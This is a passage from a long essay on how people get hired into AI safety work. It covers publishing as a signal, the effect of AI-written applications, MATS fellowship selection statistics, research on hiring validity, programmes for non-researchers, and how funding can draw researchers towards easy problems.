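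Before the advice spread, 8 of the 76 applicants who had published nothing were strong, or about 11%. Afterwards, 4 of 44 were, or about 9%. Employers still have reason to pass over people who haven't published, so applicants still have to publish, even though publishing is now weaker evidence that someone is strong.

The example assumes that the employer checks only whether something exists. An employer who reads the work can do better. If half of the strong publishers and a tenth of the others have written something excellent, an employer who reads everything will find excellent work by 8 strong candidates and 4 others. But there are now 56 pieces to read, up from 24. The example also holds the number of strong applicants fixed, although writing may be good practice. If it turned ten of the weaker applicants into strong ones, 41% of publishers would be strong.

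Spence's signals rely on being harder for weaker applicants to produce, and AI-written text erodes that difference by making it easier for them to publish. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect of language models on job applications at Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire freelancers. They found that employers would pay a good deal more for workers whose applications closely matched the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

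Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a job site that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on work histories. A similar shift in AI safety would hurt newcomers, who have no work history in the field.

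A research report with code takes much more effort than a cover letter, so AI has probably devalued it less, but even harder exercises are vulnerable. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, offered some of its 2026 applicants a test in which they assessed an imaginary line of research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of the results, appeared in May 2026 on a website other than the fellowship's own, so its official standing is unclear. Graders flagged 24 of the 393 people who took the test for misusing AI tools. Those 24 scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 55 people in the top grade, who averaged 64.4. Mentors picked only three of the 24, so the flag worked, but a post on a public site has no such flag.

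### Why employers prefer a trusted reference

Published work also doesn't show how much help its author had. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS's research staff interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. According to MATS Research, the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Both were much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, in the report's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant". The useful references were calibrated ones, from people whose standards the employer already knew.

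The report synthesizes impressions, with fewer interviews about governance jobs than about technical ones. MATS also has a stake in the finding, since its mentors write references of this kind. But the two groups of employers don't contradict each other. 80,000 Hours asked what newcomers could do to prepare, and newcomers have more control over whether they publish than over whether they have worked with a well-known researcher.

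MATS Research traces the preference to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so a weak hire takes a place that someone better could have had. Suppose a good hire benefits a team by 1 and a bad one harms it by 1. Hiring is then worthwhile if the chance $p$ that the candidate is good is above 50%. If the lost supervision raises the harm from a bad hire to 3, hiring is worthwhile only when $p > 3(1-p)$, which means $p$ must be above 75%. Even among the early publishers in the invented pool, only 50% were good.

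A calibrated reference can make up the difference. Suppose a trusted colleague would recommend 80% of strong candidates and 10% of the others. Of the 24 early publishers, the colleague would recommend about ten strong candidates and one other, so a recommended candidate would have an 89% chance of being strong. If the reference came from a professor who praises everyone, the chance would stay at 50%.

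People can vouch only for those they have worked with. AI safety is short of supervisors, and the researchers whose references employers trust often have no time for another junior, so the shortage limits references as well as jobs. Newcomers compete for fellowships partly to get a reference. A scientist with an excellent record elsewhere may have glowing references from people whom no AI safety employer knows.

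Employers fill many jobs without advertising them. One person who works on building the field guessed that 30 to 50% of the movement's paid roles are filled through referrals, volunteering that led to a job, and similar routes. A reader estimated that over 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires are made without a public advertisement. Nobody has counted, but both thought connections matter a great deal.

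Publishing can even hurt people's prospects in some careers. The 80,000 Hours adviser, asked about jobs in American policy, said that people who want to work in think tanks or as political staff should be careful how they appear online. In Washington, being known may mean that a few people can vouch for you.

### Six months of unpaid work

People who aren't researchers have more reason to doubt the advice. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how a freelance web designer tried to enter the field. She became worried about AI in late 2025, then took an introductory EA course, booked two career calls and volunteered for two AI safety organisations. She interviewed users and led the redesign of an events page for one, and redesigned and rebuilt the whole website for the other. At a conference in London she heard that she should next become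 more visible and signal her "alignment", which in hiring means commitment to the mission. She redid her portfolio, finished a short course and applied for a longer one. For six months she treated her paid work as a side project, and by June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract in AI safety.

People had repeatedly told her to write publicly. She saw the point for someone who wanted to work in communications, but doubted that it was a good use of time for a specialist in operations. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists (the field's word for people who do neither research nor policy), shared her doubts. He replied that better advice would be to show that you have already done well at the kind of work you are applying for, which for most jobs isn't writing. He made an exception for jobs where success is hard to display. For example, writing about recruiting might be one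 of the better ways to show that you can recruit.

Marais had already done much of what West recommended and had real design projects to show an employer. Perhaps six months was too short, or employers wanted something besides skill. A commenter, DW11, suspected that demand was smaller than people claimed. DW11 argued that generalists wouldn't have to work unpaid for months if the field were desperate for them, and that the market sounded more like publishing, which is famously competitive. DW11 wanted people to at least specify that the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists.

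West agreed but didn't know how to put that in an advertisement. The word "senior" would discourage talented young people. "If you can do X" would test candidates' self-confidence, and "if you have done X" would exclude capable people who had never had the chance. Asking acquaintances whose judgement he trusted for referrals would work, but he would then hire nobody from outside his circle. So a manager can come to rely on contacts without believing that well-connected people deserve the jobs.

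Savings matter here, as they did in the 2018 hiring rounds. Someone who lives on $3,000 a month and gives up half of their paid work for six months needs $9,000 to cover the lost income. Karen Maria Alston, who had tried a similar move, asked whether the field was selecting for people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because she had a family and needed an income. Marais wondered whether some selection of this kind might be appropriate, since the field depends on a small pool of donors. Preferring people who can live with insecure funding may well make sense, but unpaid work is a crude test of that, because anyone with enough money can pass it and some people who would gladly take the risk can't afford to.

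Marais had also heard rumours of exploitation. Worried people want to help, they have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Mark Aiken, another commenter, suggested that organisations replace the free work with short paid contracts for tasks such as writing a communications plan or reviewing legal templates. The organisation would get something useful even if the person turned out to be a poor fit.

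Another commenter argued that working out what to signal to an unfamiliar group is a communications specialist's job. A process that depends on this skill would select good communicators and lose engineers and project managers, whose jobs hardly require it. Even communicators are not guaranteed to succeed. Cathy Bogaart had more than 20 years of experience in communications, had worked for EA and AI safety organisations, and had followed much the same path as Marais, but she did not find the shortage that people had described to her.

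### Familiarity with the field

Aiken linked to an essay arguing that some experienced applicants fail because they lack context, meaning familiarity with a field's ideas, people and organisations. Its author had met dozens of frustrated professionals at conferences. Typically they had taken an introductory course, applied for very competitive jobs, and been rejected early without feedback, sometimes for jobs more junior than their last one. One had applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and couldn't understand being turned down in the first round, but after attending an EA conference told the author that they now did.

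Context, as the essay uses the word, includes knowledge of the field's main organisations, technical terms, well-known books, leading figures and critics. The author thought a manager filling a senior job might choose a less experienced insider over an expert they would have to argue with about which risks matter most. This is sensible for some jobs. For example, a grant-maker who doesn't know what others have tried may fund an approach that has already failed. The author thought context mattered less in operations, communications and hands-on technical research, so lacking it should not have been much of an obstacle for a web designer.

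Knowledge of this sort can also signal membership. A hiring manager at a small AI governance group replied that applicants needed to understand the core ideas and take the risks seriously, but didn't need to know the vocabulary. He thought people enjoy in-group terms partly because using them shows that they belong. Another reader had often encountered the assumption that older people are closed-minded. A third, who had just turned 50, had found people receptive.

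DW11 distinguished having context from being committed to the mission. They understood their employer's product well but didn't think much of it, and would leave for a better job. A long history in EA or AI safety suggests that someone will stay, which an employer may care about more than what the person knows. DW11 could see why a fellowship that trains researchers would worry about its graduates leaving to build more powerful AI, but saw little such risk with a web designer or an HR manager.

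Opinions differ on how long context takes to acquire. Barnes's respondents thought one course or fellowship could be enough for someone with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers wanted people with a strong record who could work independently from the start. It calls context the biggest barrier for capable people and recommends BlueDot's own free 30-hour course, so BlueDot has an interest in reaching that conclusion. If 30 hours were enough, context would be a small barrier. An Open Philanthropy employee who commented on the essay thought some senior jobs required far more, because a grant-maker has to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing AI safety plans.

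MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* offers a rough check, using the records of 2,203 applicants. It scores predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed scored 0.53 at predicting whether any mentor would pick them, and years of involvement scored 0.60. Applicants also ranked the risks from AI, and the closeness of their ranking to a reference list scored 0.65. Mentors picked 15% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with the list and 4% in the fifth that agreed least. Sharing the programme's view of the risks therefore predicted selection better than the number of kinds of activity did. This doesn't show that applicants who agreed did better research, and applicants who learn the expected order can give it.

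### Which methods predict good work

Psychologists who study hiring distinguish signs, which suggest that a person could do a job, from samples of the job itself. When a web designer applies for a design job, the websites she has built are samples and her essay on AI risk is a sign. Researchers judge a selection method by its validity, which is the correlation between people's scores on it and how well they do the job. A validity of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

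*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that earlier summaries had overstated the validity of many selection methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the revised figures with those in an influential 1998 summary. Validity varies between workplaces, and in about nine out of ten it should be higher than the figure in the last column.

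| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Work samples predict job performance well, and years of experience barely predict it. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies so much that its low end is slightly below that of work samples. No single method comes near certainty, since even a validity of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation in performance unexplained. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired. These tests therefore suit an employer with no time to train anyone, but they are little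 help in identifying newcomers who could learn quickly.

Sackett and colleagues did not include published writing or references among the hiring methods they compared. The closest evidence is that work samples did well, which supports West's advice more directly than the general advice to publish. A research report with code is a good sample for a research job, as is a policy memo for a policy job. For an office manager job, a thoughtful post about AI is mainly evidence of interest in the mission.

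Other psychologists dispute the lower figures. Most studies test a method on existing staff, who usually vary less than the applicants did, and this lowers the correlation. Earlier summaries corrected for this with a multiplier. If an employer had picked the top half of applicants by the test under study, the multiplier would be 1.67, which turns a correlation of 0.20 into 0.33. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to people hired on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the correction in those studies should generally be under 10%, and preferred to leave it out when they couldn't estimate it.

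*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) and *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) challenged this. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team maintained that a multiplier from studies of applicants can't be assumed to fit studies of existing staff. Both sets of estimates put work samples and structured interviews far above years of experience, so an employer can act without waiting for the researchers to agree.

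No AI safety organisation appears to have published a similar test of its own hiring signals against job performance. Student EA groups have tried something like it on a small scale. One compared its interview scores for an introductory course with how involved people later became. The correlations for three semesters were −0.23, 0.10 and 0.01, none distinguishable from zero.

The unsigned analysis of MATS applicants compares application scores with the ratings that mentors later gave to those who got in. These ratings don't measure job performance, but they come from researchers who supervised the person. MATS (2026) reports that in three successive groups, a standard online coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the ratings. The test may be better than that suggests, because people admitted with poor coding scores presumably had other strengths, which would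 hide some of the test's value.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the measured features of an application together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three groups. Each group had only 55 to 67 people, and the analysis used several features, so some of that fit must be chance. No single feature predicted the ratings strongly in every group, but MATS calls publications the most consistent signal and recommends keeping the question about them. This modestly supports treating formal publications as evidence of research ability, but the analysis did not test blog posts.

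References were less informative than employers' confidence in them would suggest. Of the types of reference, those from AI safety organisations were most strongly linked with acceptance. They were only modestly linked with mentors' later ratings, and most of that link disappeared after controlling for the rest of the application. The sample was small, but mentors may have been giving weight to references for information that was already in the application.

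MATS Research has proposed that fellows leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence separately. But when mentors scored fellows on four qualities in the past, one overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in all four, so mentors might mostly repeat the same opinion under each heading.

Other measures of ability agreed even less. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found a correlation of 0.05 between 87 applicants' overall scores and their results on a take-home test that Anthropic had designed. All 87 had already passed earlier rounds, which would lower the correlation. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' marks for the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme with mentors' ratings. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive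 groups, and the marks had almost no relation to whether fellows later published. An employer testing its hiring signals would first have to decide which measure of good work to trust.

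## Research fellowships as a credential

A newcomer who knows nobody in AI safety can earn a trusted reference by winning a place on a fellowship. After a few months, fellows leave with a finished project, a mentor whose standards employers know, and a familiar programme on their CV. Seeing that programme on a CV saves an employer time, because its staff have already sorted through hundreds of applicants. How much an employer should trust it depends on what the programme selected for and how relevant that is to the job.

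MATS, the fellowship whose applicant data appeared above, is the best documented of these programmes. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort. In autumn 2026 MATS is paying fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. People who get in can therefore afford to take part even without savings, which isn't true of six months of unpaid work.

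### From application to job

Applicants first fill in a general form, which takes an hour or two, and choose one or more tracks, such as empirical research or policy. Those who advance then apply to streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may also face coding tests, work tests and interviews, and MATS may send their referees a questionnaire.

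MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's records, follows the people who applied for summer 2026.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
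| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS used a language model to screen out people below a minimum standard and then to grade the rest. The grades eliminated 1,187 people before any mentor reviewed them, more than any other step did. On the empirical track, which drew the most applicants, the score was

$$0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S$$

where $R$ is research skill, $T$ is technical execution (machine learning, software engineering and mathematics) and $S$ is soft skills. $R$ counts in full only if the applicant's experience matches the streams they want. MATS multiplied it by 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 for experience further away. Someone who earns 80 out of 100 on everything would score 80 with matching experience and 64 with distant experience. This is a reasonable way to choose researchers, but a gifted manager would gain little from it.

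Mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Many applicants with such a referee had presumably worked in the field already, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reference itself. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 repeat applicants for summer 2026, about a quarter of the total.

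The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. A fellow meets their mentor for at least an hour a week, typically writes a research plan partway through, and presents the work at a closing symposium. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. About 75% of fellows continue.

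For some fellows, the programme also serves as a long work trial. MATS says that people in the stream led by Anthropic researchers often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. This is consistent with MATS's interviews with employers, who trusted their own experience of working with a candidate more than any credential.

### What a low acceptance rate shows

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gave these figures in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). For summer 2026, 5.7% of applicants received offers, which suggests that getting in has become no harder since summer 2025.

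As with CEA's vacancies, a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of the quality of the people admitted. If a programme has 100 places and 300 applicants, it accepts 33%. If 2,000 hopeless applicants join them, the rate falls to 4.3%, though the same 100 people may still get in. SPAR, a remote research programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs it, reported that many more of the applications were weak, although the number of strong ones had also risen.

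A critic in the discussion of Kidd's post thought that MATS fellows were getting worse. As a programme becomes more desirable, it attracts more people who have learned to look like what the selectors want, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The critic took a falling acceptance rate as a symptom of this, and claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said the claim was wrong and that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. He thought the critic was noticing a shift from theory to experiments.

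Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts gave a more mixed account. The fourth had more people who impressed them, but also more who were very incompetent. A few people in the eighth had apparently never thought much about the danger from AI, though most were very concerned.

MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. That conflicts with Kidd's claim of a consistent rise, unless the rise came earlier. But mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, so their ratings could stay flat even if fellows' ability changed.

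### What alumni do afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were, to about 90%, if all of them were. The 49% is a better guide than the 78% to what employers thought of the fellows, because independent researchers don't need an employer to hire them.

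More than half of the respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. When MATS asked how the programme had helped, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning experience that employers can easily recognise. Only 8% said it hadn't helped.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The unsigned analysis notes that successful alumni were more likely to answer, but gives no response rate. It also concludes that alumni credit connections and credentials more often than skills. This holds only if one adds several answers together, because better skills were the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Alumni evidently value both the training and the credential,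 but their answers can't show which one got them hired.

In its current publicity, MATS claims that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Even if both figures are exact, they don't measure what the fellowship achieved, because MATS chooses people who already have research skills and want to work on AI safety. With a placement rate of 80%, the programme would have raised the rate by 5 percentage points if 75% of equally promising people who missed out found such work anyway, but by 50 points if only 30% did.

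Kidd has said that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers. Comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one would show how much the fellowship itself contributed, as similar comparisons have done for science grants. MATS put 63 ranked applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026. It could trace them and compare them with the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers from the same streams.

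One cohort would give a rough answer. Suppose that 80% of 63 narrowly accepted applicants and 60% of 63 narrowly rejected ones later worked in AI safety. The gap would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Combining several cohorts would reduce that margin. MATS would have to account for people who came off the waiting list and those who joined another fellowship instead, because they would make MATS look less useful than fellowships in general are.

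Applicants who narrowly win a place get both the training and the name on their CV, so comparing them with those who narrowly miss out would show the combined effect of the two. To separate the effects, MATS could give both groups the same work test some months later, without telling the markers who had been a fellow. If the fellows got more jobs but did no better on the test, the credential would be the more likely explanation.

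### Applicant A and Applicant B

Chris Clay completed Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, and expected to progress easily to the next stage. Instead, he spent six months applying to fellowships without success. In August 2025 he published an argument about how these programmes affect the field, based on about 30 hours of research and conversations with roughly two dozen people. He counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. As far as he knew, only three of them were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

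Clay thought AI safety's greatest shortage of people was no longer in research. He cited a survey in which 25 leaders in EA ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills highest. But newcomers see research fellowships first, and winning one becomes the recognised mark of success. People who would do better in advocacy or management compete for research places, and those who lose may conclude that they aren't needed in the field. He noted that fellowships receive thousands of applications a year, while very few people send cold emails asking to do other kinds of work.

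The credential can also help its holders get other jobs. Clay imagined two candidates for a senior post managing people. Applicant A went through MATS, became a researcher and was later promoted to research manager. Applicant B took an MBA at a competitive business school, rose to a management job at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay believed that many employers would see A as more committed to the mission, even if B had pledged 10% of their income to charity, posted on the EA Forum or started an AI safety group. A would get this advantage from a programme that was a normal step in a research career anyway. Clay had medium confidence in most of these claims and medium to low confidence in some.

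A commenter who had done a lot of hiring said they would also choose A if they had to choose on this information alone, but for a different reason. They could train A to be an adequate manager, as they had done with similar people, but they couldn't give B enough technical understanding to decide which work to prioritise. Their standard for commitment was low, and they could hardly imagine a committed candidate failing to show it. They could think of four people they had hired who looked less committed to EA than either A or B.

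This hiring manager still conceded part of Clay's argument. Employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. The manager thought two or three of those four hires might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out. So a fellowship can help A because the person reading the CV understands the entry, even if nobody cares much about value alignment.

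A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agreed that leadership is easier to teach than technical skill. They once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an EA organisation, and all the students dropped out. One failed class is weak evidence, and the argument applies only to managers who need the mathematics.

How much a research fellowship tells an employer about management skill depends heavily on how closely the two kinds of skill are correlated. Suppose that research skill and management skill both follow a bell curve, with correlation $r$, and that a fellowship takes the top 5% of applicants by research skill. On average, its fellows are 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in research and $2.06r$ above it in management. The average fellow is then a better manager than about 73% of applicants if $r$ is 0.3, and 93% if $r$ is 0.7. Choosing the top 5% by management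 skill directly would give 98%. The hiring manager is in effect replying that $r$ is high when the job is to direct technical research, which is plausible. It is probably much lower for somebody who runs events or a press office, so an employer filling those jobs has less reason to prefer A.

Nobody has counted how often former research fellows take management jobs. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared office and fellowships in Berkeley, reported anecdotally in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) that this is rare. If so, fellowships may keep potential managers out of management more by drawing them into research than by helping former researchers beat them to the jobs.

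### Whether the field undervalues founders

Kidd made a related complaint in November 2025, arguing that AI safety gives founders and field-builders (people who recruit, train and organise others) too little credit compared with researchers and prolific writers. Research roles often bring more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers, so a talented person who could start an organisation has good reason to do research instead. He blamed the movement's academic roots, funders who had slowed the growth of young organisations, and media such as the 80,000 Hours podcast, which he said rarely interviews founders unless they also do research.

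Kidd based his case for founders on growth. He estimated that the number of people MATS gets into research work is growing by 25% a year, and applications from mentors by 50%. At 25% a year, the total would grow about sixfold in eight years, but he wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time. Adding researchers can't close the gap unless someone builds the organisations to train and employ them. Kidd admitted that many of his claims had less support than he would like, and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. He gave no figures for pay.

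Several readers disputed the premise about status. One wrote that founding an organisation already carries considerable status, at least once the organisation seems to have momentum. The hiring manager who had replied to Clay thought that leadership and strategy probably had the highest status in AI safety, though management and communications had less than they deserved. Both remarks are compatible with Kidd's complaint, because status that comes after an organisation succeeds is little help to someone deciding whether to leave a research job and start one.

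The critic who thought MATS fellows were getting worse pointed out that people without a research background had run several organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. This counts against the idea that only researchers get to lead, but the critic regretted it and thought the Centre would have done better under someone who had done research. Kidd said he didn't share that reaction, but acknowledged that the critic knew more about the Centre than he did.

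Because the field gets so little feedback, the leader of an AI safety non-profit must be able to tell good plans from bad ones without relying on a market. The critic wanted founders to show this ability by writing in public or by training under someone who does. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on others but didn't think this required original research or forum posts. Another reader could think of few successful organisations that lacked a highly experienced co-founder, and advised against encouraging junior people to found organisations.

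Recruiting can also backfire. A commenter who had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that their most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left wanting to work on it. A few months later, that person quit their job to help make OpenAI's models more capable. A field-builder who gets credit for each recruit would still get credit for this one. The commenter nevertheless guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

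### Programmes for people who aren't researchers

The imbalance that Clay described was still large in April 2026. Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 places that year, and seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 places. Their count includes part-time programmes and isn't directly comparable with Clay's. More research programmes have followed, including a fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced the same month.

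Kairos and Constellation said, based on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 leaders, that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are qualified. They counted people as qualified if they were generally competent, strongly committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. They thought organisations could hire lawyers and accountants from outside the field but needed insiders to run programmes. A shortage defined this way is partly a shortage of insiders, which would help explain why experienced professionals hear that the field is desperate for people and then can't find work in it.

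As a remedy, one of Clay's readers suggested a fellowship that would place junior staff in operations jobs at several organisations. The reader also noted that bad operations work can damage the host organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Clay had heard the same concern from employers, who were reluctant to accept inexperienced operations staff.

The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation launched in the summer of 2026, avoids this problem by giving people projects of their own. Residents spend three months in Berkeley with a stipend, a project budget and mentors from established organisations. The first cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026). Two worked as chiefs of staff to people running teams. Others organised a workshop for professionals considering a move into AI safety,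 interviewed more than ten managers to design a management course, or prepared an eight-day programme to introduce technical staff to policy work in Washington. Employers can judge these projects as samples of the work itself, which a course certificate doesn't provide.

Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want jobs will have full-time ones by August 2027, a year after the programme's end. They have published no placement figures so far. Kairos traced about 80 people who had taken full-time AI safety jobs after any of its programmes, but that total also includes people from research training and student groups, and there is no comparison group.

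MATS opened its own track for founders, field-builders and generalists in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that organisations increasingly lack managers and the field has more promising ideas than people to lead them. The cohort began on 28 September, so it has no results yet, but MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* already lists the track again for winter 2027. The credential is no longer only for researchers, though entry still favours people with impressive records. One stream asks for either experience running AI safety programmes or something like five years at a top consultancy with faster than usual promotion. Applicant B might do well there.

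Shorter and smaller options have appeared too. Gen Stream offers about 15 junior generalists a week of training in London, and Constellation now includes field-building in its Astra Fellowship. Participants have little time in a week to show employers their ability, so a programme that short probably helps them more with contacts and knowledge of the field.

Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a database in which programmes and employers share what they have learned about applicants, with the applicants' consent. Applicants can see their own records and opt out. Another programme or an employer could use the database to find someone who narrowly missed a fellowship, though mistaken assessments could spread just as easily. Kairos also hopes to use the database to measure what training programmes achieve. Because it covers applicants as well as participants, it could provide the records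 needed to compare people who narrowly got into a fellowship with people who narrowly missed.

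## How prestige affects research topics and choice of employer

In 2018 Kerry Vaughan complained that people in effective altruism took up whatever the community admired. More recent critics say much the same about AI safety researchers, and add that the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, have steered the field towards their own aims. Nearly all the evidence comes from essays by insiders and the comments on them. The writers saw many of the events themselves, but most are also defending their own research or criticising someone else's.

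### Alice and Bob

A field can drift towards easy problems even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers who have similar degrees and each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when tampering has made the usual sensors unreliable. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders renew his grant.

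Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to the problems that matter most. Funders can't easily measure whether Bob's work makes human survival more likely, but they can see that he is producing something. If Alice had stayed, they would have seen, correctly, that she had nothing to show.

Suppose 50 researchers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each funding round, 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one produce something they can show. A strict funder renews only those people. A lenient funder also renews half of the others, so 55% of the researchers on the hard problem and 90% of those on the easy one stay on after each round.

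| Problem | At the start | Strict funder, after two rounds | Lenient funder, after two rounds | Lenient funder, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 0.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Easy | 50 | 32 | 41 | 30 |

These figures follow a single intake. If 50 new people start on each problem every round, the field eventually settles at a mix that doesn't depend on how lenient the funder is. Let $p$ be the chance that a researcher produces something in a round, and $r$ the chance of keeping the grant after producing nothing. The researcher then leaves after any given round with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$, and stays for $\frac{1}{(1-p)(1-r)}$ rounds on average. In the ratio of people on the easy problem to people on the hard one, $r$ cancels out:

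$$\frac{1-0.10}{1-0.80} = 4.5$$

A more forgiving funder pays for more people on both problems, but 82% of them still work on the easy one. To change that share, the funder would have to forgive failure on hard problems more readily than on easy ones, or judge something other than output.

This calculation leaves out the value of the work, and Wentworth notes that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. In the first round, the 50 people on the hard problem produce 5 results and the 50 on the easy problem produce 40, so moving someone to the hard problem is worthwhile only if a result there is worth more than eight times as much. If it is worth 20 times as much, the field has its priorities badly wrong, and if it is worth three times as much, the field is doing well. The number of researchers on each problem would be the same in both cases, so a topic's popularity is weak evidence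 of its importance.

### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

A reviewer who later marked Wentworth's essay down on LessWrong thought that much of what he criticises is correct prioritization by tractability, or how much progress a given effort is likely to bring. In the example, the reviewer thinks a result on the hard problem is usually worth less than eight times as much as one on the easier problem. The reviewer admitted that researchers sometimes choose problems just because they are easy, and that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy. But the reviewer thought most of the essay read like a complaint from someone who prefers an approach modelled on physics and dislikes other people's taste.

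Tractability is a good reason to choose a problem. The selection model doesn't rebut this, and doesn't need to, because it explains only how the field would come to look as it does. Showing that the field has gone wrong would require arguing that particular hard problems are worth the extra failures, and Wentworth left that argument to other essays.

The reviewer also repeated a point from Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, that most work in many fields is weak, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Alignment research may be no worse than other sciences. This is reassuring only if those few can keep working. With a strict funder, the expected number of people still working on the hard problem after two rounds is 0.5.

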